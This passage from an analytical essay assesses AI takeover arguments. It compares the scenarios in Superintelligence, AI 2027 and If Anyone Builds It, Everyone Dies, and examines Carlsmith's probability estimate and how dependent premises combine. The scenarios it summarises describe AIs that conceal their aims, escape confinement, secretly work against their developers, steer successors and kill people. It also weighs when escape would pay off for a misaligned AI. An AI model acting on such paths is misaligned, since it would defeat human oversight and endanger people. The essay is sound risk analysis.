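The failure to act together is the most disputed premise. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He argues that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. He thinks people will respond to what they expect AI to do, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. The largest upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", might therefore come before the machines can replace anyone.

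His objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider why people might fail to resist. They expect the economic pressure to weaken the political and cultural means of resisting it. But they don't show that this pressure would be stronger than the opposition, which has already stopped some American data-centre projects.

That success is weak evidence about later resistance, because people's power to resist would shrink as institutions came to need them less. A strike by power-station staff could shut down a data centre today, but it would achieve nothing once robots ran the power station. Jedlička may be right that many people will object early, while their work still gives them leverage. But they would have to object to each useful step, such as an AI that processes benefit claims faster, before anyone could show that the steps together were dangerous.

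## Three takeover scenarios and how their premises combine

A published takeover scenario has to fit all eight premises into one story, so examining it can reveal steps that nobody has argued for. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland said that he and his colleagues wrote one partly because people kept predicting an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. But a convincing story can still be very improbable if it needs many things to go a particular way, so how the premises combine also matters.

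### Three stories

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. People first build a "seed AI" that depends on its programmers for most of its improvements. It then becomes better at AI design than they are, and the intelligence explosion that follows gives it the other abilities Bostrom calls "superpowers". In the third phase, it hides its abilities and aims while it escapes confinement and gathers resources. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and might begin with a strike that kills everyone and destroys any machines that could oppose it. Bostrom suggests it could use tiny self-replicating weapons that had already spread around the world undetected.

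*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 its latest AI, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person and is secretly working against the company. A committee of executives and officials sees the warning signs but votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and this successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. The American and Chinese AIs encourage an arms race, fill special economic zones with robots, and then negotiate a peace deal that replaces them both with a shared successor. In mid-2030 this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control.

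Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its developer runs it overnight on hard mathematical problems with a huge amount of computing power, and Sable also uses the time to plan. After its release, copies of Sable cooperate and get onto computers that the developer doesn't control. Sable acquires money and human helpers, then releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors build more computers and robots because they need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers. Sable eventually works out how to make itself much more intelligent without changing its aims, and people die as its machines consume the Earth's resources.

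### Which premises the authors argue for

In the table, "argued" means the authors support the premise with a reason from outside the story, such as data, a model or a historical comparison. "Stated" means they assert the premise or show it happening without such a reason. The marks are based on the whole of each work, and an argued premise may still be false.

| Premise | *Superintelligence* | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
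|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do AI research | Argued: chapter 2, from evolution and brain emulation | Argued: March 2027, from the growth in METR's time horizons | Argued: chapter 1, from the advantages computers have over brains |
| 2. Improvements compound | Argued: chapter 4, on recalcitrance | Argued: September 2027, on the length of each stage | Stated: chapter 9, where Sable makes itself far more intelligent |
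| 3. Chips, experiments and human work don't stop the loop | Argued: chapter 4, on hardware that already exists | Argued: March 2027, where bottlenecks limit a huge AI workforce to "only" a fourfold speed-up | Stated: chapter 9, where people supply more computers |
| 4. One system gets far ahead | Argued: chapter 5, on how a fast takeoff leaves rivals little time | Stated: "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain" | Stated: chapter 7, where one company makes the breakthrough |
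| 5. The system seeks control | Argued: chapter 7, on instrumental convergence | Argued: September 2027, on how training distorts aims | Argued: chapters 2 to 5, on how training produces unintended aims |
| 6. Greater ability brings power | Argued: chapter 6, by comparison with other animals | Argued: December 2027, on ordinary lobbying | Argued: chapter 6, by comparison with the Aztecs and the Spanish |
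| 7. It can reach infrastructure and weapons | Stated: chapter 6, on inventing new weapons or hacking existing ones | Stated: 2028, where generals accept "taking humans out of the loop" | Stated: chapter 8, where Sable works through people and laboratories |
| 8. It can hold what it takes | Stated: chapter 6, where the strike removes all opposition | Argued: 2028, on how fast robots could multiply | Stated: chapter 9, where robots replace human workers |

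Each of these works states every premise, including those the one-sentence version of the argument leaves out, because a story has to show each step that leads to its ending.

None of the three works gives an argument for premise 7, and none of their stories depends on breaking into a power grid or a missile force. Bostrom mentions hacking human-made weapons but thinks it might be slower than inventing new ones. Sable uses a biological virus. In *AI 2027*, a military afraid of falling behind gives the AI its authority. The stories therefore offer little support for the view that an AI would seize infrastructure over a network.

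Even Bostrom's critics have tended to pass over the later premises. Benthall restated Bostrom's argument as a list of propositions, one of which was that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence would determine the fate of the world. He provisionally accepted this proposition to concentrate on how fast intelligence would grow.

Some of the "argued" marks are generous. Lifland told AXRP that the AI in the scenario is misaligned (has aims its developers didn't intend) because that was the team's median view when they started. He recalled giving a probability of only perhaps 10% or 20% to their specific account of its aims, in which it comes to value things like power for their own sake. The scenario explains how training might produce dangerous aims, but it provides little evidence that training is likely to.

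The argument for premise 8 also depends on very fast manufacturing. In the story, the special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 24 times the limit that Epoch AI estimates one scarce part would place on humanoid robot production, though many of the robots could be of other kinds. AI Futures Project points out that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, but a car factory doesn't build other factories.

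*AI 2027* is more persuasive about why an AI might not try to escape. Lifland argues that most of the world's AI chips belong to the leading companies, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems it had left. The more it spread, the more likely people would be to notice. An AI that stayed could influence its successor and become an adviser to people in power. AI Futures Project's short summary of the race ending adds that the AI wouldn't find it very hard to get people to deploy it widely, since they already wanted to. But Lifland thinks escape would look better to an AI that couldn't pass on its aims to its successor and would otherwise lose everything.

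### The defence that a scenario is only one path

Scenario writers usually reply to criticism of a particular step by saying that the AI could have taken many others. The AI Futures Project describes its story as "one of many possible futures". Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, says that his story isn't a prediction and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a much stronger chess player, who will probably win even though nobody can predict the moves.

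Lifland considers the outcome "overdetermined" once everybody relies on misaligned AIs that run everything, and the biological weapons are only an example of what they might do. This is a reasonable defence of the scenario's details. He thinks a misaligned AI is less than 50% likely to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. It could still take over if it let them live.

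Including some improbable details also makes a scenario more realistic. Lifland gives the example of dramatic events that have a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave them all out, but over five years there is an 84% chance of at least one happening.

However, details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

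A more serious limitation of the chess comparison is that even a player strong enough to win from a normal starting position can't win with only a king. It therefore matters what resources the AI has and what it can reach. The comparison rests on the idea that we might be confident a very intelligent system would achieve its goals even if we don't know how. Nintil discusses this idea as "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge. The strong version assumes that the system will always find a way, which leaves no reason to examine how it would take over. Nintil rejects this version because people already know roughly what the laws of physics allow and can predict the main things an AI would need, such as resources, people to carry out its orders, and eventually robots.

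Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the biological attack in *AI 2027* is far from a "slam-dunk" and that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side. A reader replies in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than anyone can now describe. The reader adds that people would get their defensive technology from AIs, and that in the scenario the best AIs are all allied against them.

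The part of the reply about weapons is fair, since another weapon could replace this one. But the part about defence depends on the alliance, so the disagreement returns to premise 4, where the scenario's assumptions look less secure. Lifland says the team chose a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024. They kept that choice as the race became closer because changing it would have affected the whole story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind.

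### How *AI 2027* compares with 2026

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. Overall, measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best model scored 74.5% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, below the forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind it.

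In an update later in 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. At 75% of that pace, it expects an "Automated Coder" in mid-2027, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It said it had wrongly predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026. It also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had worse overall security than the scenario assumed, because they couldn't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents.

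The scenario's predictions have been fairly accurate so far, though its authors are the ones assessing them and the result depends on which measures they include. Almost all the evidence concerns the size of the lead and how fast AI is improving, the latter of which bears on the first three premises. The parts that depend most on premises 5 to 8 are set in late 2027 and afterwards. Someone could accept the forecast of automated coding and still reject the prediction of a takeover.

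### Carlsmith's estimate

In a 2021 draft report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He divided it into six steps that might all happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
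|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will but still seems attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
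| This leads to nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The earlier total doubles if each of the first five probabilities increases by only about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%.

His argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single leading system, so it doesn't need premises 2 to 4. Premises 6 to 8 are mostly contained in the step where humanity permanently loses power, to which he assigns a single probability of 40%.

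Thorstad objects that an AI could find power useful without trying to disempower humanity. This objection is aimed partly at Carlsmith's third step, which relies on instrumental convergence. If it lowered that step's probability from 40% to 4%, the overall probability would fall to about 0.5%. The result is no more reliable than the least supported estimate behind it, and its apparent precision can hide how little evidence there is for it.

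### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky warns of the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything can look improbable if someone divides it into enough steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities. When estimating a later step, people often forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and they avoid giving any step a probability close to 100%. They also overlook other ways to reach the same result.

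One of Yudkowsky's examples is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and suggested a 50% chance for each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so he is more likely to survive the fifth.

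Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, so his multiplication is valid. Soares, who reviewed the draft, still suspected the fallacy and thought the risk was much higher. The fallacy is hard to rule out because the number of steps is partly arbitrary. If Carlsmith had divided the loss of human power into four steps and cautiously given each a probability of 70%, the chance of all four would be 24% instead of 40%. His total would fall from about 5% to 3% without any new evidence about AI.

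Dependence between premises can greatly affect the chance that all of them are true. Suppose an argument has six premises, each with a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

Now suppose all six depend on a common factor, such as whether AI improves much faster than institutions can adapt. This factor has a 60% chance of being true. Each premise has a 95% chance if the factor is true and a 32.5% chance if it isn't. The average for each premise is still 70%:

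0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.70

But the chance that all six are true is now

0.6 × 0.95⁶ + 0.4 × 0.325⁶ ≈ 0.44

The table adds the premises one at a time.

| Number of premises | Chance that all are true, if independent | Chance that all are true, with the common factor | Chance that the newest is true, given the others, with the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% | 83% |
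| 3 | 34% | 53% | 90% |
| 4 | 24% | 49% | 93% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% | 94% |
| 6 | 12% | 44% | 95% |

If the first few premises are true, the common factor is probably true as well, so the remaining premises become very likely. Using 70% for each of them would ignore that evidence. If we know only that each of the six premises has a 70% probability, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

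The eight premises in the takeover argument aren't independent. An AI that was vastly more capable than any other would be more likely to get far ahead and to be good at persuasion, hacking and designing robots, so premises 4, 6, 7 and 8 should tend to be true together. But evidence for premise 5 might make premise 7 less likely, because if AI systems often try to gain control, people have more reason to keep them away from weapons.

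Lifland mentions another kind of dependence, between different companies' AIs. Suppose three companies each have a leading AI with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 12.5%. If the companies use similar training methods that tend to fail together, it could be as high as 50%. Lifland is unsure how strong the connection is, but it matters because an AI without dangerous aims could help people stop the others.

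### Many paths and shared premises

The probability of a takeover includes every path to one, and each scenario describes only a single path. If there were ten independent paths, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. This is the best reason not to dismiss the takeover argument just because each published scenario is improbable.

But the paths aren't independent if they all need the same premise. Suppose every path requires an AI that seeks control, and there is a 20% chance that such an AI will exist. If it does, each of the ten paths independently has a 25% chance. Each path still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only 19%. Even with 1,000 paths it would be no more than 20%, because none of them can happen without such an AI.

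Closing one of the ten paths, for example by making dangerous DNA much harder to order, would reduce the total only from 18.9% to 18.5%, while halving the chance that an AI seeks control would halve the total. Closing a single path can still be very worthwhile if that path is much more likely than the others, or if the same measure also stops human attackers.

Not every path to an AI takeover relies on premises 1 to 3. Sable, for example, does most of its work before it finds a safe way to make itself more intelligent. Not every path relies on premise 4 either, but each needs some reason why other AIs don't stop the takeover. In *AI 2027*, the American AI has a lead and also makes a deal with its Chinese rival.

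Every path in which an AI deliberately takes control depends on premise 5. Every such path also depends on premise 6, if that premise includes power from large numbers of AIs or from human trust as well as from superior intelligence. The paths share premise 7 only in a broad form. An AI needs some way to affect the physical world, but it could use human helpers, robots or a laboratory instead of a power grid or nuclear missiles.

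Premise 8 is part of the definition of a takeover, so every path needs it, and gradual disempowerment needs a version of it too. Evidence that people could always recover control would therefore count against all these scenarios, while evidence that AIs don't seek control would leave gradual disempowerment possible.

A shared premise can become more likely as people build more systems. Premise 5 doesn't require every AI to seek control, and one might be enough if the others didn't stop it. If 100 separately developed systems each had an independent 1% chance of seeking control, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. 100 copies of the same model would probably share the same aims, so the chance for them might be little more than 1%.
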